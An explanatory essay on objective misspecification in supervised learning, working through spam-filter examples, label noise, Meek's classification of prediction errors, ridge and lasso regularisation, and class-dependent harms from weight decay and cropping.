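# Objective misspecification in supervised learning and the role of regularisation

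## What supervised training minimises and what its designer wants

In supervised learning, a program learns to predict answers from examples that include the answers. Engineers use it to filter email, to recognise speech and as a stage in training language models. The designer chooses a formula that scores how badly a candidate program fits the examples, and a computer searches for the program with the lowest score. Objective misspecification occurs when the lowest-scoring program is not the one the designer wants.

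What supervised training minimises can differ from what its designer wants in two main ways. The answers recorded in the examples may differ from the answers the designer has in mind. The formula being minimised also usually includes a penalty, or regulariser, that grows with some property of the program, such as the size of its internal weights, whatever the program predicts. This shifts the minimum. Designers add the penalty on purpose, because programs that fit their examples very closely often do badly on new ones. Regularisation is a standard remedy for that problem, but it can also lead training to favour a program the designer doesn't want.

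### The training objective

An email provider building a spam filter, for example, wants a program that separates spam from legitimate mail. It has past messages and a record of which ones recipients reported as spam.

Each message is an input, x. The intended target, t(x), is the function that gives the answer the designer considers right for each message. The recorded answer is the label, y, which is 1 if the recipient pressed the "report spam" button and 0 if not. The filter is a function f(x; θ), where θ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A simple filter has one weight per word. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the total into a probability of spam. The model class is the set of all functions that f can produce with different values of θ.

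The loss, ℓ, measures how badly a prediction misses the label. A common choice is the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the recorded label. A filter that gave the label a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1; one that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.6. The average loss over the n training messages is the training error. Training then looks for the θ that minimises

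J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + λ R(θ)

Here R(θ) is the penalty, for instance the sum of the squared weights, and λ is the penalty weight, which sets how much R counts relative to the loss. Statisticians call the procedure empirical risk minimisation when λ is zero.

A mail filter will be used on new messages, so what matters in practice is its expected loss over the whole stream they come from. The intended target t does not appear in the formula and affects training only through the labels.

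### From the intended answer to the answer on a new message

Several steps connect what the designer wants to how the mail filter treats new messages, and each can fail separately. Labels stand in for the intended target, a loss measures the filter's errors against those labels, and a penalty added to the loss gives the training objective. The optimiser then finds a solution, which the filter applies to new messages.

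The designer's goal may itself be unclear. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) examines messages that one reasonable user would call spam and another would keep, and concludes that even an optimal filter does poorly on them unless it takes each user's preferences into account. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) avoided this difficulty by defining the correct label as the majority opinion of a hypothetical infinite population of users. By that standard, even expert labels were inaccurate. Volunteers on the web marked 59.6% of 80,476 messages as spam, while the organisers of TREC, a series of public evaluations of search and filtering software, had marked about 57% of the same messages.

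Next comes the step from target to label. People who sort messages on request get 3% to 7% of them wrong, according to earlier studies that Cormack and Kołcz cite, and the report button may do worse, since the provider has to treat silence as approval. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, add that real users are often inconsistent and sometimes malicious. The kind of error matters as much as the amount. Random slips scatter, and a filter can average them out over many messages. A bias is a regularity like any other, and if most recipients report the newsletters they once signed up for, the filter will learn that newsletters are spam. (A report button arguably measures annoyance, which makes its output a proxy label, a stand-in that merely correlates with the intended answer.)

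The choice of loss also determines how much each kind of error counts. Sending a job offer to the spam folder does more harm than letting an advertisement through. Cormack and Kołcz point out that when one filter loses less legitimate mail and another lets less spam through, the better of the two depends on how much the user minds each mistake. The plain logistic loss gives both mistakes equal weight by default, whatever the user's preference.

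Adding the penalty then moves the minimum, and a penalty on squared weights moves it towards smaller weights. This can help. Cormack and Kołcz trained 17 filters on the volunteers' labels, which contained many errors. One filter was a support vector machine, a classifier with a setting C that multiplies the loss, so a lower C makes the penalty relatively stronger. When they scored the filters by the organisers' labels, the support vector machine came last with C at 100, with an error of 5.99%, and first with C at 0.1, with an error of 1.82%. When they scored it by a second set of volunteers' labels, the same change in C reduced the error from 9.71% to 6.76%. The stronger penalty had kept the filter from fitting wrong labels, but scoring by the volunteers' less accurate labels showed only part of the improvement.

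The optimiser then has to find the minimum, and it may stop short. Several parameter settings may also score about equally well on the training data. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Goal Misgeneralization* how two such settings can still disagree on new cases. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leaning towards some kinds of solution) and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters.

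Finally, the new cases may differ in kind from the old ones, which is called distribution shift. A system can then fail even though nobody specified anything wrongly. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the model had to ask the user for their values first. The examples were all correct. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied "What's 6?" before answering. It had learned to ask at least one question first, a rule that fitted every example as well as the intended one did. Shah and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which the system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

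### Three yardsticks of accuracy

So "accurate" can mean low training error, low error against the labels (the expected loss on new messages, measured against the recorded label) or low error against the intended target (the expected loss on new messages, measured against the intended answer). An invented mail stream shows how much these three errors can differ.

Suppose one message in ten is a newsletter the recipient subscribed to. The designer counts these as legitimate, but recipients report 70% of them. On all other mail, the recipients' labels are right 98% of the time. For simplicity, this example counts mistakes instead of using the logistic loss.

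The first filter memorises the recorded label of every training message and repeats it. It gives a new message the label of the most similar training message, which is always of the same kind. The second filter treats all newsletters as spam and gets everything else right. The third matches the intended target. For a large training set, their errors are as follows.

| Filter | Training error | Error against the labels | Error against the intended target |
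|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises the reports | 0% | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| Treats newsletters as spam | 4.8% | 4.8% | 10% |
| Matches the intended target | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |

The 4.8%, for example, is the sum of 3% from newsletters that nobody reported (30% of one tenth) and 1.8% from slips on the rest (2% of nine tenths). Each filter does best on one measure. A provider that has only the reports can compute the first two columns but not the third, so it would pick the second filter, which serves the designer worst.

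Much smaller label errors can also make a comparison between filters misleading. Cormack and Kołcz consider a filter with a true error of 0.5%, scored by labels that are wrong 6% of the time. If all its mistakes fall on wrongly labelled messages, they count as correct and the measured error is 5.5%; if none do, it is 6.5%. A filter with a true error of 1% will have a measured error between 5% and 7%, so the worse filter may well appear more accurate.

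Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found the same split in image recognition. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and paid workers to check them. The workers rejected 2,916 labels, about 6% of the total, and for 1,428 of those images a majority agreed on a different label. The researchers then scored 34 existing models on just these 1,428 images, once with the original labels and once with the corrected ones. With the corrected labels, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first.

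On the complete set, where wrong labels are rare, correcting them left the ranking largely unchanged. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of such mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%, a level that ordinary company data could easily reach. The size of the reversal calls for some caution, because the algorithm used a ResNet-50's predictions to flag the images and propose the new labels, which probably gave similar models an advantage on this subset.

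### Meek's classification of prediction errors

Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, offers a way to trace wrong answers to their source. He defines a prediction error as any disagreement between the trained classifier and the intended target, on a training example or a new one. He holds fixed the training set, the learning algorithm and the features, which are the measurements of each message that the algorithm receives. He calls a function learnable if the algorithm would return it for some training set.

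A mislabelling error is a training example whose label differs from the intended answer. A representation error occurs when no learnable function classifies every training example correctly, either because the features omit what distinguishes two messages or because the model class is too limited. For example, the TREC definition of spam depends on whether the sender has a current relationship with the recipient, which a filter that reads only the text may be unable to tell.

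A learner error occurs when some learnable function gets the whole training set right but the algorithm returns one that does not. Meek divides these errors by comparing scores on the training objective. If a fully correct function scores better than the one returned, the search missed it, and this is an optimisation error. If every fully correct function scores worse, even a perfect search would pass them over, and Meek calls this an objective error. The remaining type, the boundary error, occurs only on new cases, when the classifier gets a message wrong but would get it right if retrained with that message, correctly labelled, added to the training set.

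Meek proves that these types cover every prediction error. When a classifier gets a training example wrong and the training set contains a wrong label, there is a mislabelling error. If all the labels are right, there is a learner error if some learnable function fits them all, and a representation error if none does. When the classifier gets a new example wrong but makes no mistakes on the training set, one can add the example with its correct label and retrain. If the new classifier gets the enlarged set right, the mistake was a boundary error. Otherwise, the earlier reasoning applies to the enlarged set.

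The proof shows that at least one kind of fault is present, but not which fault caused the error. A single wrong label anywhere in the training set satisfies the first clause, even if it had no influence on the message in question. The data is not always enough to tell the types of fault apart, either. Meek imagines two objects with different labels but identical features. One label may be wrong or a feature may be missing, and only a person who knows the intended answer can decide which.

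According to Meek, regularisation is the most common source of objective errors. His example is logistic regression, the method behind the word-weight filter above. If some set of weights separates the two classes, scaling up those weights brings the joint probability of all the labels arbitrarily close to 1, while a single misclassified example keeps it at one half or below. In that case, without a penalty, no solution that misclassifies a training example can be the best one. A penalty on the length of the weight vector discourages this scaling. In Meek's two-dimensional illustration, the classifier separates the training points with no penalty (λ = 0) but misclassifies some of them at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

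Meek calls a learning algorithm "consistent" if it fits the training set whenever some function in its model class does so. Such an algorithm never makes learner errors. This differs from the usual meaning in statistics, where a consistent method is one whose estimates approach the true value as the data grow. The memorising filter in the table is consistent in Meek's sense, but its error against the labels would never fall below 7.7%, however many reports were added, even though 4.8% is attainable. A consistent learner also fits the wrong labels along with the right ones. Meek acknowledges that an inconsistent learner may generalise better, and suggests retraining at several values of λ to see whether a given mistake comes from the penalty.

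### Objective misspecification, model misspecification and overfitting

Objective misspecification is broader than Meek's objective errors, because wrong labels and a poorly chosen loss can also put the minimum in the wrong place. It is easily confused with two other conditions.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relationship. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates this with a straight line fitted to data that follow a quadratic curve. The data contain more than enough points to determine the line, but the best line depends on which part of the curve they cover, and it fails elsewhere. Overfitting, by contrast, happens when the model is too complex for the amount of data, so noise drives the estimate.

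A thought experiment separates all three. If the provider had unlimited reports of the same kind as before, overfitting would disappear. If the model class also contained every possible function, so would model misspecification. Any remaining distance between the minimum and the intended target would be due to the objective. In the invented mail stream, with no penalty, the minimum would then be the filter that treats newsletters as spam, which is wrong on 10% of messages. Steinhardt makes the related point that a model can predict the observed signal well and still be wrong about an unobserved quantity of interest, especially if the model is misspecified.

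Improving one of these conditions can make another worse. Northcutt and colleagues stress that their large networks had not overfitted in the usual sense, because they matched the original labels better than smaller networks did on images outside the training set. They suggest, but do not test, the explanation that greater capacity lets a network reproduce systematic labelling mistakes that a smaller one cannot capture.

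*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the AI safety term "outer alignment" for the problem of closing the gap between the specified loss function and the goal its programmers intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats "outer alignment" failure as another name for goal misspecification. Objective misspecification is that failure in supervised learning. It differs from overfitting and model misspecification, which can ruin a filter even when its objective is exactly what the designer meant.

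## How a penalty moves the solution

How far a penalty moves the minimum depends on how tightly the training examples pin down each parameter. For a weak penalty, a short calculation gives the distance. Let L(θ) be the training error and θ* the setting that minimises it, where the slope of L is zero in every direction. With the penalty added, the minimum lies where the slopes of the two terms cancel:

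∇L(θ) + λ∇R(θ) = 0

Here ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. Near θ*, the slope of L grows in proportion to the distance from θ*, so ∇L(θ) is approximately H(θ − θ*), where the matrix H holds the curvature of L. The slope of R barely changes over a short distance, so its value at θ* will do. Solving for θ gives the new minimum:

θ_λ ≈ θ* − λH⁻¹∇R(θ*)

The term λ∇R(θ*) is the gradient of the penalty, and H⁻¹ divides it by the curvature of L. For the same penalty gradient, the solution therefore moves furthest in directions where L is nearly flat. The data contain the least information about these directions, since many parameter values fit the examples about equally well. The solution hardly shifts where L curves steeply, because even a small move would add a lot of training error.

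Because L is flat at its minimum, a small λ raises the training error only in proportion to λ², while it lowers R in proportion to λ. The formula requires a smooth loss and penalty, a loss that curves in every direction, and a λ that is small compared with the curvature.

### Ridge and lasso

In linear regression the prediction is a weighted sum of the features and the loss is the squared error, so an exact version of the formula exists. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, were concerned with data in which the features are strongly correlated. Ordinary least squares, which uses no penalty, then tends to produce weights that are much too large, some of them with the wrong sign. Their remedy amounts to adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the sum of the squared errors. If X is the table of features, with one row per example, Y the list of labels and I the identity matrix,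 the solution is

ŵ(λ) = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY = ŵ − λ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ŵ

where ŵ is the least-squares solution. The second form matches the approximate formula except that λ now adds to the curvature, which keeps the result correct for large λ as well. (The loss here is a sum over the examples, not an average. Most textbooks on regression use this convention, and it affects what a given λ means.)

In *Linear Model and Extensions*, Ding (2024) splits the solution into perpendicular directions. Along each one, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares solution by d²/(d² + λ), where d² measures how much the training examples vary in that direction.

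Suppose the words "prize" and "winner" nearly always appear together, with a correlation of 0.98 over 50 messages, and both features have been rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. The examples vary much more in the direction where both features rise together (d² = 99) than in the direction where one rises as the other falls (d² = 1). If least squares gives the words weights of 3 and −1, setting λ to 1 multiplies the average of the two weights by 0.99 and halves the difference between them, so the new weights are 1.99 and −0.01. The score of a message one unit above average on both words falls only from 2 to 1.98, while the score of a message one unit above average on "prize" and one unit below on "winner" falls from 4 to 2. The approximate formula is inaccurate here because λ is as large as the smaller d², and it would have removed the difference between the weights altogether.

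Label noise makes the weights in the flat direction unreliable. Hoerl and Kennard show that this noise makes the least-squares weight vector too long on average. Its expected squared length exceeds the true value by σ²Σ(1/d²), where σ² is the noise variance. In the two-word example, the flat direction contributes 99 times as much to this excess as the other direction.

Ridge regression makes weights small but rarely zero. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996, penalises the sum of the absolute weights and can set some of them to exactly zero. For a single weight whose unpenalised value is w₀, Ding gives the solution in closed form. Minimising ½(w − w₀)² + λ|w| gives

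w = sign(w₀) · max(|w₀| − λ, 0)

This rule, called soft-thresholding, moves the weight toward zero by λ and stops if it reaches zero. On the same problem, a ridge penalty of (λ/2)w² gives w₀/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, unpenalised weights of 3 and 0.5 become 2 and 0 under the lasso but 1.5 and 0.25 under ridge. The ridge penalty's pull weakens as the weight approaches zero, but the lasso's stays at λ, so the lasso sets small weights to exactly zero, whether they reflect noise or a weak but real signal. When features are correlated, the usual algorithm soft-thresholds one weight at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until the weights stop changing.

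Both penalties can also be written as a limit on the size of the weights. According to Ding, every ridge solution minimises the training error among all weight vectors whose squared length stays within some limit. Jensen and Ramirez, in *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, object that two values of λ could produce weight vectors of the same length, in which case one of them would not be the minimum. That can't happen with the formula above, because every factor d²/(d² + λ) falls as λ rises, and the length falls with it. Their sounder objection is that fixing the limit in advance is a different procedure from fixing λ. The λ that matches a given limit changes from one training set to the next, and the usual results on bias and variance apply to a fixed λ.

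### Bias and variance with one weight

A model with a single weight is enough to show when the shift helps. Suppose that labels follow y = wx plus noise, with a true weight w of 1 and noise of mean zero and variance σ² = 5. The squared feature values in the training set add up to S = 10. Over many training sets of this kind, least squares gets the weight right on average but scatters around it with a variance of σ²/S = 0.5. Ridge multiplies each of those estimates by 10/(10 + λ), which reduces the scatter but makes the weight too small on average. The mean squared error of the weight is the square of this bias plus the variance:

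MSE(λ) = (λ²w² + σ²S) / (S + λ)²

| λ | Average weight | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

The derivative of the mean squared error with respect to λ is 2S(λw² − σ²)/(S + λ)³. It is negative below λ = σ²/w² and positive above it, so the best λ is this ratio of the noise variance to the squared true weight, which is 5 here. The penalty gives a lower error than least squares for any λ between 0 and 20, and a higher error above 20. If the true weight were 3, the best λ would be only 0.56, and a λ of 5 would raise the error from 0.50 under least squares to 1.22.

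Ding states, leaving the proof as an exercise, that ridge gives the same weights as least squares run on the real examples plus some invented ones, all labelled zero. In this case, λ = 5 is the same as adding one invented example with x = √5. At the best λ the error is σ²/(S + λ), or 5/15, which least squares would achieve with 50% more real data. The invented example is false, but the real ones are so noisy that adding it still reduces the error.

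A smaller error in the weights means better predictions. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (2021) shows, by expanding the square, that the squared error of the weights equals the extra expected loss on new cases when the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The penalty improves predictions by making the training error worse. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) gives the standard formula for how far the training error understates the error on fresh labels for the same inputs. This gap grows with the covariance between each label and the model's prediction for it, which measures how closely the model follows individual labels. In the one-weight example, a λ of 5 adds 1.67 to the expected training loss, summed over the examples, but narrows the gap from 10 to 6.67, so the expected loss on fresh labels falls by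 1.67.

Rosset and Tibshirani prove that the bias and variance of least squares are both at least as large on new inputs as on the training inputs. They were surprised to find that ridge regression with a heavy penalty has less variance on new inputs, which can make its total error smaller there too.

### Hoerl and Kennard's existence theorem

Hoerl and Kennard proved that the one-weight result extends to any number of weights. For every linear regression problem with noisy labels and no redundant features, some λ above zero gives the ridge weights a lower expected squared error than the least-squares weights.

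The proof compares the slopes of the variance and the squared bias at λ = 0. The total variance is σ²Σd²/(d² + λ)², which falls as λ increases from zero, and falls very steeply if some d² is close to zero. The squared bias is λ²Σα²/(d² + λ)², where each α is the true weight along one of the perpendicular directions. Because of the factor λ², its slope at λ = 0 is zero. A small penalty therefore reduces the variance while adding almost no bias. The proof also shows that the error keeps falling until λ reaches at least σ²/α²max, where αmax is the largest of these true weights.

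The lecture notes *Kernel machines* give a stronger version, in which the improvement holds, for small enough λ, for every linear combination of the weights and hence for the average error of the prediction at any input. The limit on λ depends on the true weights and the noise, so the notes remark that ridge always does better if someone supplies a suitable λ.

The theorem's main limitation is that it guarantees a good λ exists without identifying it. No single λ is good for all problems, because a large enough true weight makes any fixed λ harmful. Hoerl and Kennard acknowledge that choosing λ seems to require an upper bound on the true weights, but they argue that real weights are never infinite and that people who know the process behind the data can tell which values are reasonable. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* describes a formula that needs no such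 bound because it sets the amount of shrinkage from the data. When estimating three or more quantities from normally distributed observations with equal, known variance, the formula has a lower expected total squared error than the raw observations, whatever the true values are.

The theorem also assumes that the labels equal a weighted sum of the features plus noise that averages to zero. The "true weights" are the weights that reproduce the average label. If recipients consistently report as spam the newsletters they signed up for, the true weights classify those newsletters as spam, and lowering the error that the theorem measures moves the filter closer to that mistake.

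The benefit shrinks as data accumulate. In the one-weight example, the best possible penalty reduces the error by a third when S is 10, but by only 0.5% when S is 1,000. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* proves more generally that the improvement from a squared-weight penalty disappears asymptotically.

The proof also does not cover the logistic loss of the spam filter. The solution in such models has no explicit formula, and according to *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025), this makes it unclear whether ridge lowers the mean squared error. The case for a penalty is still strong when some set of weights separates the two classes. The unpenalised weights can then become extremely large, and because the mean squared error averages squared errors over training sets, a few such sets can account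 for most of it.

### A correct exception that the penalty overrides

A penalty can also do harm in the same situation. Suppose a spam filter checks for two words, "offer" and "interview". Its training set has 99 spam messages that contain only "offer" and one genuine job offer that contains both words. Every label is correct. Each feature is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, so the spam messages have features (1, 0) and label 1, and the job offer has features (1, 1) and label 0.

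The filter computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no constant term, and treats a message as spam if the score is above zero. Any weights with w₁ > 0 and w₁ + w₂ < 0 classify all 100 messages correctly, for instance 1 and −2. Training minimises the logistic loss, summed over the messages, plus (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). If p₁ is the probability of spam that the filter gives to the 99 messages and p₂ the probability it gives to the job offer, the slopes are zero when

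99(1 − p₁) = p₂ + λw₁ and p₂ = −λw₂

The filter's classification of the job offer changes where that message's score is exactly zero. There p₂ is one half, so w₂ = −0.5/λ and w₁ = 0.5/λ. The first equation becomes 99(1 − p₁) = 1, which gives p₁ = 98/99 and w₁ = ln 98, or about 4.58. The change therefore occurs at λ = 0.5/ln 98, about 0.109. The objective has a single minimum for each positive λ, and this minimum moves smoothly as λ changes, so the classification can change only at that value.

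| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Probability of spam, 99 messages | Probability of spam, job offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.47 | −8.81 | 0.998 | 0.09 |
| 0.109 | 4.58 | −4.58 | 0.990 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.15 | −0.90 | 0.959 | 0.90 |

At λ = 1 the filter gives the job offer a 90% probability of being spam, even though the training set includes that message with the correct label. This happens because p₂ cannot exceed 1, so the second equation limits the magnitude of w₂ to 1/λ. The penalty therefore limits the weight of any word that appears in only one training message, however clearly that message contradicts the rest.

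This is an objective error in Meek's sense, because every weight vector that classifies all the messages correctly has a higher penalised objective than the minimum. Errors appear in his illustration at values of 0.5 and 1, which are not directly comparable with 0.109 because he penalises the length of the weight vector instead of its square and uses different training points.

Whether more data of the same kind corrects the mistake depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average. With 9,900 spam messages and 100 job offers, the tipping point for a summed loss rises to 10.9, so a λ of 1 no longer overrides the exception. If the loss is averaged over the messages, as in the objective J, the tipping point stays at about 0.0011 however many messages arrive, and a filter with a fixed λ above that value would keep sending these job offers to the spam folder.

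The one-weight model shows the same difference. Suppose the squared feature values average 1. With ten examples, a λ of 0.5 on the average loss and a λ of 5 on the summed loss both shrink the weight to two thirds of its least-squares value. With 10,000 examples, the penalty on the average loss still gives two thirds, while the penalty on the summed loss gives 99.95%. A λ that stays fixed relative to the average loss leaves a bias even with unlimited data, when there is no overfitting left to prevent. A λ that shrinks towards zero relative to the average loss as the data grow need not leave this bias.

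### Penalties as prior beliefs

A squared-weight penalty also has a reading in Bayesian statistics, which Hoerl and Kennard mention and Ding sets as an exercise. Suppose that, before seeing any data, an engineer believes that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and that the noise in the labels is normal with variance σ². By Bayes's rule, the most probable weights given the data are those that minimise

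Σ(errors²)/(2σ²) + Σ(weights²)/(2τ²)

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ², which has the same form as the best λ in the one-weight example, with the prior variance in place of the squared true weight. In that example, λ = 5 corresponds to a belief, with odds of about two to one, that the weight lies within 1 of zero. The lasso corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at zero.

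Such a belief is about the weights, whose size depends on the units of the inputs. A length in metres needs a weight 100 times larger than the same length in centimetres, so its squared penalty is 10,000 times larger, although the predictions are identical. In the job-offer example, if an engineer records the presence of "interview" as 10 instead of 1, a much smaller weight on that word can be enough to outweigh "offer", and the penalised minimum classifies all 100 messages correctly at every value of λ.

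Ding describes the usual convention of rescaling every feature to the same variance before applying the penalty, but adds that analysts may not want to do this when the features have concrete meanings. The convention is itself a choice about what to penalise. A word found in one message out of 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the feature by about ten, which would be enough to rescue the job offer.

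Grosse (2013), in *Prior knowledge and overfitting*, doubts that the squared-weight penalty works in linear regression because it expresses a belief about the weights. He generated data with 100 features and fitted them without a penalty. As he added training examples, the error on new cases rose at first and peaked when there were about as many examples as features. At that point the algorithm could still fit every example exactly, but only with enormous weights. Adding the penalty removed the peak. He then centred the penalty on the exact opposite of the correct weights. With few examples this did worse than no penalty, but it still removed the peak and kept the error lower than with no penalty as he added more examples. Grosse concludes that the penalty encodes knowledge of how the algorithm fails without it, rather than knowledge of where good solutions lie.

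The one-weight model supports much of this. If the penalty is λ(w − c)², which pulls the weight towards c instead of zero, the best λ is the noise variance divided by the squared distance between c and the true weight. With c = −1, the opposite of the true weight, the best λ is 1.25 and the error is 0.44, still below the 0.50 of least squares. An improvement over least squares is therefore no evidence that the belief was correct. The belief does affect how strong the penalty can be before it does worse than least squares. A λ of 5 helps when the penalty is centred on zero but raises the error to 0.67 when it is centred on −1.

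### Preferences without a penalty term

Training still favours some solutions over others when λ is zero. When a linear model has more features than examples, many sets of weights can fit the data exactly, and they all have the same loss. Ding shows that as λ approaches zero, the ridge solution approaches the shortest of these weight vectors. Grosse also chose the shortest vector for his unpenalised fits when he had fewer examples than features. Researchers call this kind of preference implicit regularisation because it comes from the algorithm rather than from a term in the objective.

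Stopping the optimiser early has a similar effect. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes the weights in small steps down the slope of the loss. If it starts from zero and takes t steps of size η on half the sum of squared errors, it covers a fraction 1 − (1 − ηd²)ᵗ of the distance to the least-squares solution along each direction. This fraction grows quickly where d² is large and slowly where d² is small. In the example of "prize" and "winner", 69 steps of size 0.01 cover the full distance in the direction in which both words rise together and half the distance in the other. The weights are then 2.00 and 0.00, close to the 1.99 and −0.01 that ridge regression gave at λ = 1.

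Early stopping can also override a correct exception. In the job-offer example, with no penalty and both weights starting at zero, the first step raises w₁ by 49η and lowers w₂ by only 0.5η, so the filter treats the job offer as spam. Enough further steps would correct this. If training stops too soon, the filter makes the same mistake as under a strong penalty, but Meek's classification would count it as an optimisation error, because weights that classify every message correctly score better on the objective than the weights training returned.

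## Which cases and features lose when a penalty is added

A penalty that lowers the average error can still make some answers worse. The lost job offer was an exception among 99 spam messages, but a penalty can also do harm when no training example contradicts the others.

### The larger of two features

Suppose a program has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. The label is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The program receives two features. The first describes the bird's shape and equals the label in every training photograph. The second describes the background and is 3 for water and −3 for land. Every waterbird in the training set happens to be over water and every landbird over land, so both features predict the training labels perfectly.

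The prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 reproduce all the labels. The squared length is 1 for the weights (1, 0), which use only the shape, and 0.11 for (0, 1/3), which use only the background. The smallest weights that fit are (0.1, 0.3), with a squared length of 0.10. With these weights, the shape contributes 0.1 to the prediction for a waterbird over water, and the background contributes 0.9.

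For a waterbird over land, the same weights give 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the program classifies it as a landbird. The training error is zero, and so are both errors on new photographs of the same kind. The fault appears only after a distribution shift, when the program misclassifies every bird that appears against the other background. If the designer had wanted to classify backgrounds, the same weights would give the right answers. The penalty depends on a feature's scale, not on whether the designer intended the program to use it.

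A smaller λ does not help, because the training error depends only on w₁ + 3w₂. For any λ above zero, the minimum keeps the weights in the ratio 1 to 3, and λ changes only their size. Gradient descent started from zero without a penalty gives the same ratio. In general, a feature whose scale is s times the other's supplies s²/(1 + s²) of the prediction. If both features were on the same scale, each would supply half, the prediction for a waterbird over land would be exactly zero, and nothing in the training photographs could break the tie.

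Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive the general form. They split the data into perpendicular directions and rescale each one to unit variance. In these coordinates the squared-weight penalty becomes

λ Σⱼ vⱼ²/sⱼ²

where vⱼ is the weight on direction j after rescaling and sⱼ² is the variance of that direction in the original data. A direction with nine times the variance therefore costs a ninth as much to use. Their remedy, called whitening, is to fit the model to the rescaled data, so that the penalty charges every direction equally.

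Whitening was tested on linear classifiers that take the internal features of a trained neural network as input. One test used Waterbirds, an existing dataset of photographed birds placed on water or land backgrounds. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, by 13.5 percentage points. The usual method, rescaling each feature separately, did 23.6 points worse than whitening because it leaves the correlations between features in place.

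Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often appear with the label "contradiction". Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that the task may require models to use it. Whitening helps only if the high-variance directions are the unintended ones and the features vary separately in some examples. The features in the invented example never vary separately, so whitening would leave the weights at (0.1, 0.3).

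### Accuracy class by class

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, measured how regularisation changes accuracy for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They began with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples under the original labels. Here the copies were random crops of each picture. They trained a ResNet-50 network with minimum crop sizes ranging from 100% of the picture down to 8%, and averaged 20 training runs at each setting. Smaller crops raised the average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns.

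They then varied weight decay, as the squared-weight penalty is usually called in neural networks, and again some classes gained accuracy while others lost it. For each class they tested the hypothesis that the regulariser had raised accuracy. At 95% confidence, they rejected it for 4.5% of classes with random cropping and 30.3% with weight decay. For another network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, the figures were 0.1% and 78.8%. Many more classes failed to benefit from weight decay than from cropping, though the test does not measure how much accuracy any class lost.

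Cropping harms some classes more than others partly because it makes some labels wrong. Balestriero and colleagues showed crops of various sizes to six trained networks. The networks could recognise some classes from 8% of the picture, but for others the crops began to lose the necessary information at about 50%. A crop that no longer shows the object keeps the object's label, so the same crop setting adds more wrong labels to some classes than to others. This cannot explain the effect of weight decay, which does not change the pictures or labels. Weight decay may harm some classes because they depend on weights that the penalty shrinks too far, similar to the case of the lost job offer.

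The harm also carried over to a different task. The researchers froze the networks they had trained on ImageNet and fitted a new linear classifier to iNaturalist, a dataset with 10,000 classes. Random cropping during the ImageNet stage alone reduced accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%.

Balestriero and colleagues estimated how much accuracy is lost by using one setting for all classes. The best single cropping setting averaged 77.29% accuracy, while taking each class's best result from any of the models would give 79.37%. To recover some of the difference, they applied cropping only to the classes that benefited from it, but the other classes still lost accuracy at the same pace as before.

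Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, explain why this remedy failed. A small crop from a picture of a car may show little except a wheel, so the network learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel. Leaving the wheel pictures uncropped doesn't correct this, because the misleading examples come from the car class. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the cropping of the classes that the network was wrongly predicting, accuracy on the affected classes rose by 2.5%.

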